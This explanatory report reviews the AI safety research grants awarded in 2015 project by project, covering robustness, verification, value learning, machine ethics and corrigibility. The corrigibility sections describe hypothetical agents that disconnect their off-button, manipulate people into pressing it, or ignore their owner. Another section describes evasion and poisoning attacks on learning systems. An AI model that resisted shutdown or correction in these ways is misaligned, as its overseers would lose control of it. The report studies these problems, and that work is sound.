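Universities received 29 awards and 86% of the money. Seven awards, worth $750,487, went to non-profits outside universities, and one went to IDSIA. Companies were not eligible. The figure for non-profits is probably too low, because the list sometimes gives the lead researcher's university instead of the organisation that would do the work. Wallach's award is listed under Yale, but the Hastings Center, an ethics research institute, planned to hold the workshops. Steinhardt's award is listed under Stanford, but the Center for Applied Rationality ran the summer programme.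 If these two awards were counted, non-profits would have nine, worth $1,018,537, or 15% of the total.

University affiliation is also a poor guide to whether a researcher was new to AI safety. Bostrom's group at Oxford, for example, had studied the subject for years. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and had taken an early interest in risks from AI. It thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects without the competition.

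## Awards for robustness, verification and explanation

The ten projects in the largest category dealt mostly with systems that already existed in 2015, such as image classifiers, service robots and driver assistance. Such projects could get priority only as first steps towards keeping advanced AI safe, and the published summaries and abstracts vary in how much detail they give about this connection. The full proposals were much longer, so some teams may have argued for the connection there but left it out of their abstracts.

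### Changed conditions

A learning program adjusts its settings until it makes few errors on past examples, and its designers hope that new cases will be similar. Percy Liang of Stanford pointed out that they often are not, for instance when users' preferences change or a sensor stops working, and that the resulting failures are often "silent and difficult to diagnose". His example, in Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016), is a self-driving car that performs well in most conditions but arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster.

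Liang's main proposal was minimax training. Let *L*(*θ*, *P*) be the average error of a program with settings *θ* on cases from a distribution *P*. Ordinary training looks for

min over *θ* of *L*(*θ*, *P*).

Minimax training considers a whole family *F* of distributions and prepares for the worst of them:

min over *θ* of [max over *Q* in *F* of *L*(*θ*, *Q*)].

For example, pedestrian detector A might miss 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog, while detector B misses 3% in clear weather and 6% in fog.

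| Share of cases in fog | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95% | 3.15% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

If 5% of the past examples were in fog, ordinary training selects A. If the designers think any share of fog up to 50% is plausible, both detectors perform worst at 50% fog, and minimax training selects B. If the designers set the upper limit at 10% instead, minimax training selects A.

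The result therefore depends on the choice of family, but Liang's abstract refers to a "safe" family without saying how to choose one. A narrow family gives little protection, while a very broad one can make the program too cautious for anyone to want to use. The guarantee covers only the chosen family, and the figures above do not measure performance in snow.

For conditions outside the family, Liang proposed tests that would run while the system was working, detect when an assumption had failed and trigger a reasonable fallback. He also wanted programs to infer the process behind the training data instead of only reproducing the right answers. They would do this by comparing averages and correlations in the data with those that various hidden causes would produce. The summary connects this to a car that passes its tests but "does not understand the human values underlying the desired outputs".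 Understanding those values goes far beyond finding hidden variables, and the abstract does not explain how the statistical method would achieve it.

Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago worked on the overconfidence of statistical programs in unfamiliar cases. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (2018) attributes this overconfidence to the same assumption that future data will resemble past data.

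Ziebart also proposed to plan for the worst case, but he defined it as the worst possible answers that still matched previous observations. These are close to the observed answers when there is plenty of relevant data, but with little data many answers remain possible, and the program has to hedge. Ziebart planned to apply this to "covariate shift", in which some inputs become more or less common but the relationship between an input and its correct answer stays the same.

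His method would also account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is assigned a loss of 100 and braking needlessly a loss of 1. If a conventional program estimates a 0.5% chance of a pedestrian, the expected loss is 0.5 from driving on and about 1 from braking, so the car drives on. But if the past data is consistent with any chance up to 5%, the expected loss from driving on could be as high as 5, while the loss from braking is never more than 1. A car using Ziebart's approach would therefore brake. Because it plans for the worst case consistent with the data, it would also brake more often when the road was clear.

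Neither abstract discusses systems more capable than people. Liang did have long-term ambitions. He compared his programme to the statistical theory that had supported 25 years of machine learning, and he hoped for AI that would be "safe-by-design". Ziebart mentioned human-level intelligence only to contrast people, who become less certain in unfamiliar situations, with programs, which tend to become more certain. Both projects are plausible first steps, because a powerful AI system would meet conditions missing from its training. But the system might create some of those conditions itself, and its designers would have trouble including them in a family beforehand.

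### Unfamiliar inputs

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wanted AI systems to cope with things their designers had not thought of. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) distinguishes "known unknowns", the uncertain aspects of the world about which a computer can reason explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its models do not capture. For example, a self-driving car can estimate the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, but it may have no category for a sofa lying in the fast lane.

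The usual way of training a classifier makes this worse. If its designers trained it on a thousand kinds of object, it treats everything it meets as one of the thousand, as Dietterich explained in Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016). Anomaly detection adds a separate check on whether the input is strange. One simple measure, from a talk by Dietterich, is the "surprise" of an observation:

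score = −log *P*(*oₜ₊₁* | *oₜ*, *aₜ*).

*oₜ* is what the system observed at time *t*, *aₜ* is what it did, and *P* is the probability its model assigned to the next observation. With logarithms to base 2, an observation with a probability of one half scores 1, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 scores about 10. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm and takes a safety action, such as slowing down and pulling over. The system raises constant false alarms if the threshold is too low and misses real dangers if it is too high. Designers cannot tune the threshold on examples alone, because they don't have examples of every unknown object.

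Dietterich planned to combine anomaly detection with conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works as follows:

1. The designers set aside some labelled images, say 99, that they did not use for training.
2. They give each one a "nonconformity" score, which measures how badly the image fits its correct label. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label.
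3. They rank the scores and take the 95th smallest as a cut-off. Suppose it is 0.9.
4. For a new image, the program outputs every label with a score of 0.9 or less, which here means every label with a probability of at least 10%.

If the classifier gives 70% to "pedestrian", 25% to "cyclist" and 5% to "dog", the output is "pedestrian or cyclist". The new image's score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the output contains the true label at least 95% of the time. In general, for *n* images and an acceptable error rate *α*, the cut-off is the *k*th score in the ranking, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up.

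This reasoning holds only if the new images come from the same source as the 99. It fails for the sofa, because the true label is not on the list. The classifier might give "dog" a probability of 95%, and the program would then output "dog" alone. Dietterich proposed including an anomaly score in the nonconformity score. A sufficiently strange object would then fit every label badly, and the program would return no labels, which could prompt it to ask a person.

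He also wanted to change how AI systems plan. A system would first make sure that its actions avoided unsafe outcomes and only then choose the most valuable one, instead of simply maximising expected value. It would also monitor as many variables as possible to detect unexpected side effects. Such monitoring is relevant to Russell's argument that a system will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. A factory controller with a sensor in the river could detect the pollution, but its designers would still have to make it stop polluting.

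The project's title also promises explanation, but the abstract is almost entirely about detecting anomalies and acting cautiously.

Fuxin Li's project, *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, was one of the few on deep learning. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (2016), changing an image in ways too small for a person to see could sharply increase a network's error rate. Li proposed to estimate how far a new image is from the kind of data the network handles well. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and nearly all points in that space look like static. Realistic pictures lie on or near a much smaller surface within it, called a submanifold. Li wanted to use an image's distance from this surface as a warning, so that a robot would not make a dangerous manoeuvre because it had misperceived something.

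Much depends on how one measures the distance. An invisible change alters the picture only slightly, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison could easily miss it, and the abstract does not specify an alternative. Li also planned to study why training succeeds and to reduce the months of manual tuning it required. That work would mainly make deep learning easier to use, so the project's value for safety depends on the confidence estimates.

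Dietterich called safe behaviour in open worlds a critical challenge for future AI. Li's abstract does not connect the work to future systems, except by expressing a hope for more robust networks. A very powerful system's ability to recognise when to stop and ask a person would be less useful if the person could no longer judge the answer, or if the system had a reason to avoid being interrupted.

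### Proofs and guarantees

Testing shows how a system behaves only in the cases tried, whereas formal verification covers every case that meets the stated assumptions. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer consider it intractable to make autonomous vehicles safe by testing alone. Verification reduces the testing needed by ruling out large classes of bad behaviour at the design stage.

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon worked on cyber-physical systems, which combine computer decisions with physical motion. A simplified car shows what a proof about one looks like. The car is travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*, and its brakes slow it at a rate *b*, so it needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. Its controller makes a decision every *ε* seconds and can accelerate at a rate of up to *A*. By the next decision the car may have covered *vε* + *Aε*²/2 and reached a speed of *v* + *Aε*,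 so the controller may accelerate only if

*d* ≥ *vε* + *Aε*²/2 + (*v* + *Aε*)²/(2*b*).

At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 5, *A* = 2 and *ε* = 0.5, the car brakes unless the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away.

The proof is by induction. If the car can stop in time at the start of an interval, it can still stop in time at the end, whether it brakes or accelerates under the rule. So it will never hit the obstacle, however long it drives. The proof covers infinitely many speeds and distances, and it holds even if a learned program chooses the acceleration, provided that something enforces the rule. But it assumes that the brakes work as described and that the sensors measure *d* correctly, so it doesn't hold on ice or when a camera misses the obstacle.

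Platzer had already used his verification tool, KeYmaera, to analyse ACAS X, a system for preventing collisions between aircraft. The analysis took considerable effort, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016). This was worthwhile for a system with worldwide impact but would discourage most other developers. Platzer proposed to reduce this work and extend the tool to systems that rely more heavily on AI.

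Alex Aiken of Stanford was concerned with errors in the software itself. A bug often makes an ordinary program crash, but AI software tends to keep running and give slightly worse answers. If a program reports a 12% chance of rain when correct code would have reported 8%, nobody can tell from one day's weather. *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems* (Aiken, 2015) proposed writing the software together with a proof that it does what the mathematics requires, and maintaining both as the software changes.

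He chose four algorithms for drawing conclusions from probabilistic models:

- Junction Tree calculates probabilities exactly.
- Gibbs sampling draws random samples whose frequencies approach the right probabilities in the long run.
- Mean Field replaces a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it.
- Loopy Belief Propagation passes estimates back and forth between variables, and may never settle on an answer.

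"Correct" means something different for each of these, so Aiken also planned a library of the necessary mathematics in a form that a computer could check. The lay summary, unlike the abstract, describes a system that would itself generate such algorithms and prove them correct.

Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, wanted certificates of accuracy for approximate calculations. Large problems require approximation because they involve too many combinations to check, and even 30 yes-or-no variables have about a billion. Without such a guarantee, it is impossible to rule out "completely unexpected behaviors or catastrophic failures", according to Ermon's summary for the Future of Life Institute. If a car calculates a 0.5% chance that a pedestrian will step out, a certificate might show that the exact answer under its model is between 0.3% and 0.8%. A range of 0.3% to 5% would be just as valid, but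 the car would have a reason to slow down because the chance could be as high as 5%.

The two Stanford projects would complement each other. Aiken's proofs could show that a program implements Mean Field correctly, even when Mean Field is a poor approximation. Ermon's certificates would reveal the poor approximation, but a programming error could make a certificate wrong. Neither would show that the model describes the real world. Ermon listed that as a separate requirement for safety in his project slides for the Future of Life Institute.

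Aiken made the clearest connection to advanced AI, while Ermon made none. Aiken argued that nobody could say much about the risks of future systems, but that any such system would probably involve complex software and advanced mathematics. This is a reasonable argument for the general method, but the four algorithms themselves would matter only if future AI used them. Proofs about an inference algorithm also do not show that a system has acceptable goals.

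Platzer's abstract is also about cars, aircraft and robots. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018) later argued more broadly that AI will have to move safely through the physical world however it develops. That makes his work relevant to many possible futures, though a superhuman program could do great harm through computer networks without controlling a vehicle.

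### Attacks on learning systems

Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne studied attempts to fool learning systems. These systems are useful because they adapt to data, but an attacker who controls some of the data can exploit this. Rubinstein listed online advertising, computer security, credit scoring, health analytics and electricity grids among the areas where people have an incentive to make such attacks.

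He considered two kinds of attack. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a trained system misclassifies it. Take a spam filter that adds 2 points for each suspicious word, subtracts 1 for each ordinary word and blocks any message with more than 3 points. A message with four suspicious and three ordinary words scores 5. The sender can get it through by removing one suspicious word or adding two ordinary ones. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training data. A spammer might send many harmless messages containing a suspicious word until the filter learns to ignore it.

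Rubinstein proposed to treat both as optimisation problems: find the change that does the most damage without exceeding a limit on its size. For evasion, with an input *x*, a change *δ* and a limit *r*, the problem is

max over *δ* of ℓ(*x* + *δ*), where the size of *δ* is at most *r*,

and ℓ measures the system's error. A program can search for the answer by making a small change in the direction that increases the error fastest, shrinking the total change if it exceeds the limit, and repeating. It needs the slope of ℓ at each step, which a technique called automatic differentiation can calculate from the system's own code. The same tool could therefore test many different learning systems, without a new analysis for each.

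A successful search shows that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one is weaker evidence of robustness, because the search may have stopped at a change that is only the worst among similar changes. Such a tool can also help attackers, although they could write one themselves.

Rubinstein called the software a first step towards "general-purpose, secure machine learning" (according to the Future of Life Institute) and did not mention advanced AI. His project is relevant to later systems because they too would probably learn from data that outsiders could influence, but it did not address how to contain an AI system that might itself be the attacker.

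### Understanding between people and machines

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted robots to answer questions about their own behaviour. Some older AI programs, such as theorem provers, can do this almost automatically by listing the rules they used. A mobile robot has no such list because it combines camera images, uncertain estimates and several programs that run at once.

Veloso planned to work with flying robots and CoBots, which are mobile service robots. Her team would record what a robot sensed and did over time, then search the record for the parts that accounted for a particular action. A person could ask why the robot had taken a longer route, learn that it had sensed a blocked corridor, and correct the error if the corridor was clear. Veloso expected explanations to make robots safer and people more willing to trust them.

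Those two aims can conflict, because a convincing explanation may increase trust even if it is wrong. Basing explanations on recorded data and on how the robot's software makes decisions reduces this danger. Veloso described her subject as "current and future" autonomous systems, but her examples were autopilots, medical assistants and service robots. The work is relevant to advanced AI because people can correct a system more easily when they understand why it acted. The abstract does not discuss systems with a reason to mislead their operators, which would be a much harder case.

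Long Ouyang's project concerned misunderstandings in the other direction, when a program takes a request too literally. In program synthesis, a user describes a goal, often with a few examples of inputs and outputs, and software proposes programs that fit. Ouyang observed that such software is "truthful rather than helpful". For example, if a user asks for a word that starts with "a", it might return just "a".

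People avoid this mistake by considering why the speaker chose those words, a subject that linguists call pragmatics. Ouyang proposed to give the software a model of how users choose their examples. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(goal | request) ∝ *P*(request | goal) × *P*(goal).

Suppose "a" and a longer word are equally likely goals at the start. Someone who wanted only "a" would usually ask for the letter itself and might ask for "a word that starts with a" 10% of the time, while someone who wanted a longer word might use that phrasing 90% of the time. Given that phrasing, the software should assign a 90% probability to the longer word. The inference becomes recursive when the model of the user includes the user's expectations about how the software will interpret the request.

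Ouyang's abstract presents this as a way for people without special knowledge to write programs, and does not mention superhuman AI. But the mistake is a harmless version of the one in Bostrom's example of the machine that makes people happy with electrodes. In both, the result satisfies the request but defeats its purpose. Ouyang's method depends on the user choosing words or examples to convey a goal, so it would help less with things people care about but would never think to mention.

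## Awards for value learning, machine ethics and control of advanced AI

Ouyang's software would infer what a user meant by a single request. Twelve other projects dealt more generally with what goals an AI system should have and whether people could still change them once the system was very capable.

These projects had three different goals, which a household robot can illustrate. A robot that makes coffee every morning without being asked has learned what its owner wants. One that won't take the neighbour's coffee when the cupboard is empty has a moral constraint. One that its owner can switch off halfway through making coffee is open to correction. A robot can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, it might understand its owner perfectly and help him rob a bank, or be scrupulously honest and still lock out an engineer who came to change its goals.

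### Learning what people want

Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley aimed to work out mathematically how the harm an AI system does to a person depends on both how well its objective matches the person's values and how capable it is. Better decision-making helps people if the objective matches their values, but it can leave them worse off if the objective is wrong, according to the abstract in Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016).

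The project built on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what reward a person wants from the person's actions. The program can do this with Bayes' rule, as in Ouyang's project, using actions in place of a request. It needs a model of the person that gives the probability of those actions for each reward the person might want.

The technique has two drawbacks for a machine meant to help people. A robot that adopted the reward it inferred from a coffee drinker would try to get coffee for itself. The technique also treats people as if they were unaware of the robot, whereas a cook who knows that a robot is learning from her may slow down and exaggerate the important steps. Russell proposed a cooperative version, in which a person and a robot play a game with a shared payoff that only the person knows at the start. This gives the robot a reason to watch and the person a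 reason to teach. The two can also have different abilities, so a six-armed robot would learn what the cook was trying to make without copying her movements.

Russell also wanted to account for the limits of human and machine reasoning. A machine should not conclude that people don't mind cancer just because they haven't cured it. And a robot doesn't have a minute to calculate the best way to catch a falling glass. Russell planned to use metareasoning, the study of how much to think before acting, and bounded optimality, which means finding the best program that a given computer can run.

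Owain Evans of Oxford focused on how algorithms model people. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose the best possible actions for getting what they want. Evans gave several reasons why this is false, which appear in the abstract in Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016): people cannot compare as many routes as Google Maps can, they often misunderstand how their surroundings work, and they procrastinate.

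Procrastination shows how the assumption can produce a wrong preference. Suppose a student has an essay to write. Writing it takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit worth 10 units later. Each day, she gives half weight to anything that happens after that day.

| Choice | Effort as it feels today | Benefit as it feels today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write today | −6 | 5 | −1 |
| Write tomorrow | −3 | 5 | 2 |
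| Never write | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The student puts the essay off until the last day because writing it tomorrow always looks best. On the last day she can no longer put it off, and not writing it looks better to her than writing it, so she never does. A program that assumes she plans perfectly would predict that she writes the essay if the benefit is more than 6. Because she didn't write it, the program infers that the benefit is at most 6, and might offer to withdraw her from the course.

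A program that accounts for her bias can estimate the benefit more accurately. On the last day, she judged half the benefit to be less than the effort of 6, so the benefit must be below 12. If she sincerely planned each day to write the essay the next day, the benefit must also be above 6, since otherwise the plan would not have appealed to her. The true value, 10, is within this range.

More observations can make the first program's mistake worse. Suppose it assigns a 20% chance each day that a student who cares about the essay will put it off, and a 90% chance for one who doesn't care. Each delay raises the odds that she doesn't care by a factor of 4.5. After five delays, a program that started with even odds gives the wrong answer a probability of more than 99.9%. Kumar reports that Evans and colleagues later found that such mistakes can become arbitrarily bad even in simple, everyday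 situations.

But the better program has to be given the bias. A student with no bias and a benefit of only 5 would also leave the essay unwritten, so her behaviour on the last day is consistent with both explanations. According to a later Future of Life Institute article, some researchers worry that inverse reinforcement learning may be fundamentally unable to tell behaviour that reflects human values from behaviour that does not, because people are inconsistent. Evans planned to compare the algorithms' conclusions with people's own judgements about their preferences. Those judgements are useful evidence, although people can also be wrong about what they want.

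Evans ended by asking whether such methods could ever learn all of human values. One difficulty is that people care about much more than their actions can show, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Someone may care what happens to humanity in 500 years without ever facing a choice that reveals it. De Font-Reaulx thinks an AI system could fill such gaps by inferring some values from others, because values have a rational structure. For example, a person who exercises only to stay healthy probably also values clean air. If this is right, even a perfect model of human bias would be only part of the solution.

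Kaj Sotala asked whether a machine would have the right concepts. A system that understood "harm" as visible injury could learn that people want to avoid harm and still treat fraud as acceptable. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (2016), Sotala planned a literature review and experiments on whether AI systems could learn concepts the way people do. He hoped to use deep learning for "moral concepts", which people use to express their moral values. He also wanted to study how much learning from rewards shapes human concepts and values.

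Sotala was encouraged by similarities between human concepts and those of deep networks, such as their arrangement in hierarchies, but these are fairly weak evidence that the concepts themselves match. Fuxin Li's project started from the fact that invisible changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. A network can therefore classify ordinary pictures as people do while using different categories. It could likewise match human judgments about ordinary cases of "harm" or "consent" but differ on the unusual cases, which matter most.

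Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, proposed an AI system whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved, which avoids having to work out people's goals. For example, an operator might decide 100 of the 10,000 cases that arise each day, while the system learns to predict those decisions and handles the other 9,900 itself. The proposal, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, was a compromise between two arrangements. Having a person make every decision while the system only advises is safe, but it becomes slow and expensive as systems improve. Giving the system a goal and leaving it alone is efficient, but dangerous if the goal is wrong.

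Evans wanted a system to recognise that the student values her essay despite her delays, whereas a system that accurately predicted her decisions would put the essay off too. However, the predictive system would also be less likely to pursue a badly mistaken goal with great skill. If it accurately predicted that its operator would let an engineer switch it off, it would let the engineer do so.

Christiano identified two problems to solve. The system might wrongly predict the operator's decision and do harm before anyone noticed. The operator might also be unable to judge the case, for instance if the system had designed a chemical plant that no person could understand unaided. Correctly predicting an uninformed decision is of little use, so Christiano also wanted to find ways to help operators oversee such work. The summary does not describe a mechanism for achieving these aims.

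### Moral constraints

Value learning can give a machine its user's aims, but other people also need protection from those aims. Three machine ethics projects tried to provide that protection.

Daniel Weld of the University of Washington worked on planning programs, which search through possible sequences of actions for one that achieves a goal. Such programs cannot tell good side effects from bad ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning*. Weld wanted to give these programs social norms that people could trust them not to knowingly violate.

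A norm of this kind works differently from a penalty. Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine by a fast route in 2 minutes, with a 5% chance of knocking someone over, or by a slow route in 3 minutes, with a 0.1% chance. If its designers count a collision as 10 minutes of delay, the fast route totals 2.5 minutes (2 + 0.05 × 10) and the slow route 3.01, so the robot takes the fast route. A norm that the chance of a collision must stay below 1% excludes the fast route, however much time it saves.

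The robot can follow the rule only if it recognises a collision. Weld therefore included "vocabulary grounding", which connects words such as "harm" with what a machine can perceive and predict. Because the rule covers only what the robot does "knowingly", a planner can cause a side effect it didn't foresee without breaking the rule. A list of norms also protects only what someone thought to put on it. Dietterich's plan to monitor as many variables as possible would help with the problem of unforeseen side effects.

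Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova studied decisions that people and machines make together. Groups usually decide by combining everyone's preferences, for instance by voting. But three members of a five-member medical team might vote to send a patient's records to an insurer without permission. That decision would be wrong even though the vote accurately represented their preferences. Rossi proposed to replace such procedures with a "fusion" of preferences and ethics, which would check that the members' preferences were consistent with safety rules and ethical principles, as Kumar's *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (2016) explains.

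The rules would include basic ethical "laws" and more sophisticated constraints with priorities that could depend on the context. A privacy rule might normally forbid sharing a patient's record, for example, but have lower priority if a doctor needed the record to save the patient's life. Rossi planned to create a "conflict resolution engine" for such cases and to adapt existing ways of representing preferences. One of these, the CP-net, records preferences that depend on other choices, such as white wine with fish and red wine with meat.

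Machines rarely know for certain whether an action will break a rule. An absolute ban on any risk of injury would keep every self-driving car in its garage, so Rossi proposed to limit the probability of a violation:

*P*(violation) ≤ *δ*.

A limit of *δ* on the risk of a violation is much stricter if it applies to a whole year of operation than if it applies to each decision. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

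Vincent Conitzer of Duke University asked where an AI system's moral rules should come from. Most AI systems judged actions only by their consequences, but people also consider rights, family roles, promises and intentions. For example, a hospital worker who reads a celebrity's medical file out of curiosity and tells nobody may cause no harm, but most people would think the worker did something wrong. According to the Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer's team planned to build these considerations into an AI system.

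The team would first look for morally relevant features in philosophy, in surveys and by applying machine learning to people's judgements. It would then decide how to weigh features that conflict, with help from game theory and from social choice theory, the study of how to combine the views of a group. A simple version could score how wrong an action is as

*w*₁ × harm + *w*₂ × broken promise + *w*₃ × invasion of privacy,

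and choose the weights that best match people's answers.

Conitzer's team also hoped that the system would help people notice their own mistakes, such as partiality towards friends. This seems difficult for a system that learns from those same people, but it could work if the system found, for instance, that people judged the same theft more leniently when a friend committed it. The team could then set the weight on friendship to zero. But friendship does matter morally in some cases, such as deciding whom to visit in hospital, so someone has to decide which influences are mistakes, and data about people's judgements cannot settle that alone.

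Only Conitzer's abstract mentions highly advanced AI systems. Rossi and Weld wrote about cars, robots and other technology already in use or in development. Their methods might be useful later, but a very capable planner could find actions that satisfied every written rule and still did harm. A system with firm moral rules may also resist people who want to change those rules, unless one of them is to accept correction.

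### Agents that accept correction

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wanted to find designs that would remove a capable system's incentive to resist shutdown or reprogramming. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (2016), it would not be enough to make sure that a system's attempts to deceive its programmers failed. A corrigible system would treat its own goals as work in progress and help its programmers find the errors.

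The "shutdown problem" is a small model of this difficulty. The task is to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason either to prevent the press or to cause it. Suppose the agent scores 10 if it finishes its work and *s* if it obeys the button. If *p* is the probability that someone presses the button, its expected score is

10(1 − *p*) + *sp*.

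If *s* is less than 10, the agent gains by lowering *p*, perhaps by disconnecting the button. If *s* is more than 10, it gains by pressing the button itself or frightening someone into doing so. Only *s* = 10 removes both incentives, so the designers would have to match the two scores exactly in every situation. Even then, the agent would be indifferent to whether the button was pressed, and would have no reason to repair a broken button or put one on a new machine it built.

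Russell's value-learning project led to a different approach in 2016, in which the robot is uncertain about its objective. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead without asking is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the robot announces the plan and leaves the off-switch alone, the owner will stop it when the plan is bad, and the average rises to 9. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

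This incentive depends on the owner's judgement. If he makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, leaving the switch alone is worth only 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7, and the robot does better by ignoring him. The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of what he wants. Value learning can therefore support correction while a system is uncertain, but it does not fully replace corrigibility, especially if the system becomes confident in a mistaken conclusion.

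Fallenstein's proposal covered several other basic questions, including how to describe an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The standard theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player from the board, but a real AI system runs on a computer that it or somebody else could alter. Another question was "ontology identification", or how to find the things a goal refers to when a system's picture of the world changes. For example, an eighteenth-century engineer might have told a machine to keep a house full of caloric, the fluid that people then believed was heat. If the machine later learned modern physics, it would find no such fluid and would have to work out that the engineer wanted the house to be warm.

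Fallenstein compared this theoretical work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's. In 1903, Tsiolkovsky published the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, long before anyone could build a rocket for spaceflight. The comparison supports starting early, but Tsiolkovsky could rely on Newton's laws, which also govern real rockets, while in 2015 nobody knew what principles an advanced AI system would follow. Fallenstein accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought that failing to prepare could be worse.

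### Why a machine cannot prove its successor safe

Ramana Kumar, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, studied AI systems that improve themselves. A cautious system should adopt a new version of itself only if it has established that the new version will act safely. It cannot predict everything a more capable version will do, so it has to reason about the design in general. Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016) includes his abstract, which describes the logical problem this creates.

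Suppose the present system, A, and its successor, B, both use a set of logical rules *T*, and each acts only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. Let □*S* mean that *T* proves the statement *S*.

1. A knows that B will take an action *x* only if *T* proves that *x* is safe. So if B does *x*, then □(*x* is safe).
2. A wants to conclude that *x* really is safe. For that, it needs to prove that □(*x* is safe) implies that *x* is safe.
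3. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if *T* proves "□*S* implies *S*", then *T* already proves *S*.
4. A can therefore justify its trust in B only for actions that it can prove safe itself. If it could justify that trust for every possible action, *T* would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which *S* is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The statement "□(0 = 1) implies 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent. If *T* proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent *T* cannot prove its own consistency. Ramana Kumar used this form of the argument. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a harmful action is safe, so A cannot rely on B's proofs without ruling out an inconsistency.

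The proof of Löb's theorem resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). The proof assumes that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", and uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*".

1. If *T* proves *L*, it can also prove that it has done so. By the definition of *L*, it then proves *S*. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves that □*L* implies □*S*.
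2. Together with the assumption, this lets *T* prove that □*L* implies *S*.
3. But "□*L* implies *S*" is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
4. *T* can therefore prove □*L*, and step 2 then gives *S*.

One way around the obstacle is for A to use stronger rules than B, by adding an assumption that whatever B's rules prove is true. B would then have to give its own successor even weaker rules. A system that started with five such assumptions would run out after five replacements, even though a self-improving system should be getting more capable.

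Researchers had proposed other partial solutions, but only as proofs on paper. Ramana Kumar planned to build simple agents that used them, partly to show the developers of proof-checking software what support such reasoning would need. The project cost little and had a narrow aim. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) acknowledged that proofs about AI were premature because nobody had clear specifications to prove, but held that a highly reliable system would eventually need a formal argument.

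The obstacle affects systems that insist on proof. People trust their colleagues without proof, and an AI system could accept a high probability that its successor is safe. MIRI later developed a theory of this kind of reasoning. Kumar describes the theory as some formal support for the idea that agents can be reasonably confident in their own future conclusions. But even a small chance of error could matter if a system replaced itself thousands of times.

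### The case against proofs

Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA thought that researchers were relying on the wrong method. In the summary in Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), he argued that mathematical proofs about self-modifying machines suffer from paradoxes and require unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving much at all". He had three objections:

- A proof relies on an idealised description of the world and of the rules people want a machine to follow.
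- Because of Löb's theorem, a system that relies on proofs gradually loses trust in its future versions.
- Finding a useful change that is also provably beneficial takes either enormous foresight or an impossibly long search.

Ramana Kumar was trying to solve the problem raised by the second objection, and Fallenstein's project also looked for formal foundations. FLI funded all three, which was reasonable when nobody knew which approach would work, although nothing in the published record shows that the review panel set out to support competing approaches.

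Steunebrink's alternative was "experience-based AI". Such a system would start with a small amount of code and make many tiny, reversible changes to itself. It would try each change without first proving anything about it, rely on it more if experience supported it, and drop it if not. Teachers would guide the process. According to Davey (2016), in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, Steunebrink described a "pedagogy" for deciding what to teach, in what order and how to test it. If a system failed a test, its teachers would repeat the lesson or rethink their approach.

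This avoids Löb's theorem because the system doesn't need to prove that its successor is safe. It also gives people a chance to find mistakes while the system is still weak. But tests, unlike proofs, can miss rare accidents. A change that causes an accident once in 1,000 uses has about a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without one. To be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about three million tests without an accident, under conditions that matched real use.

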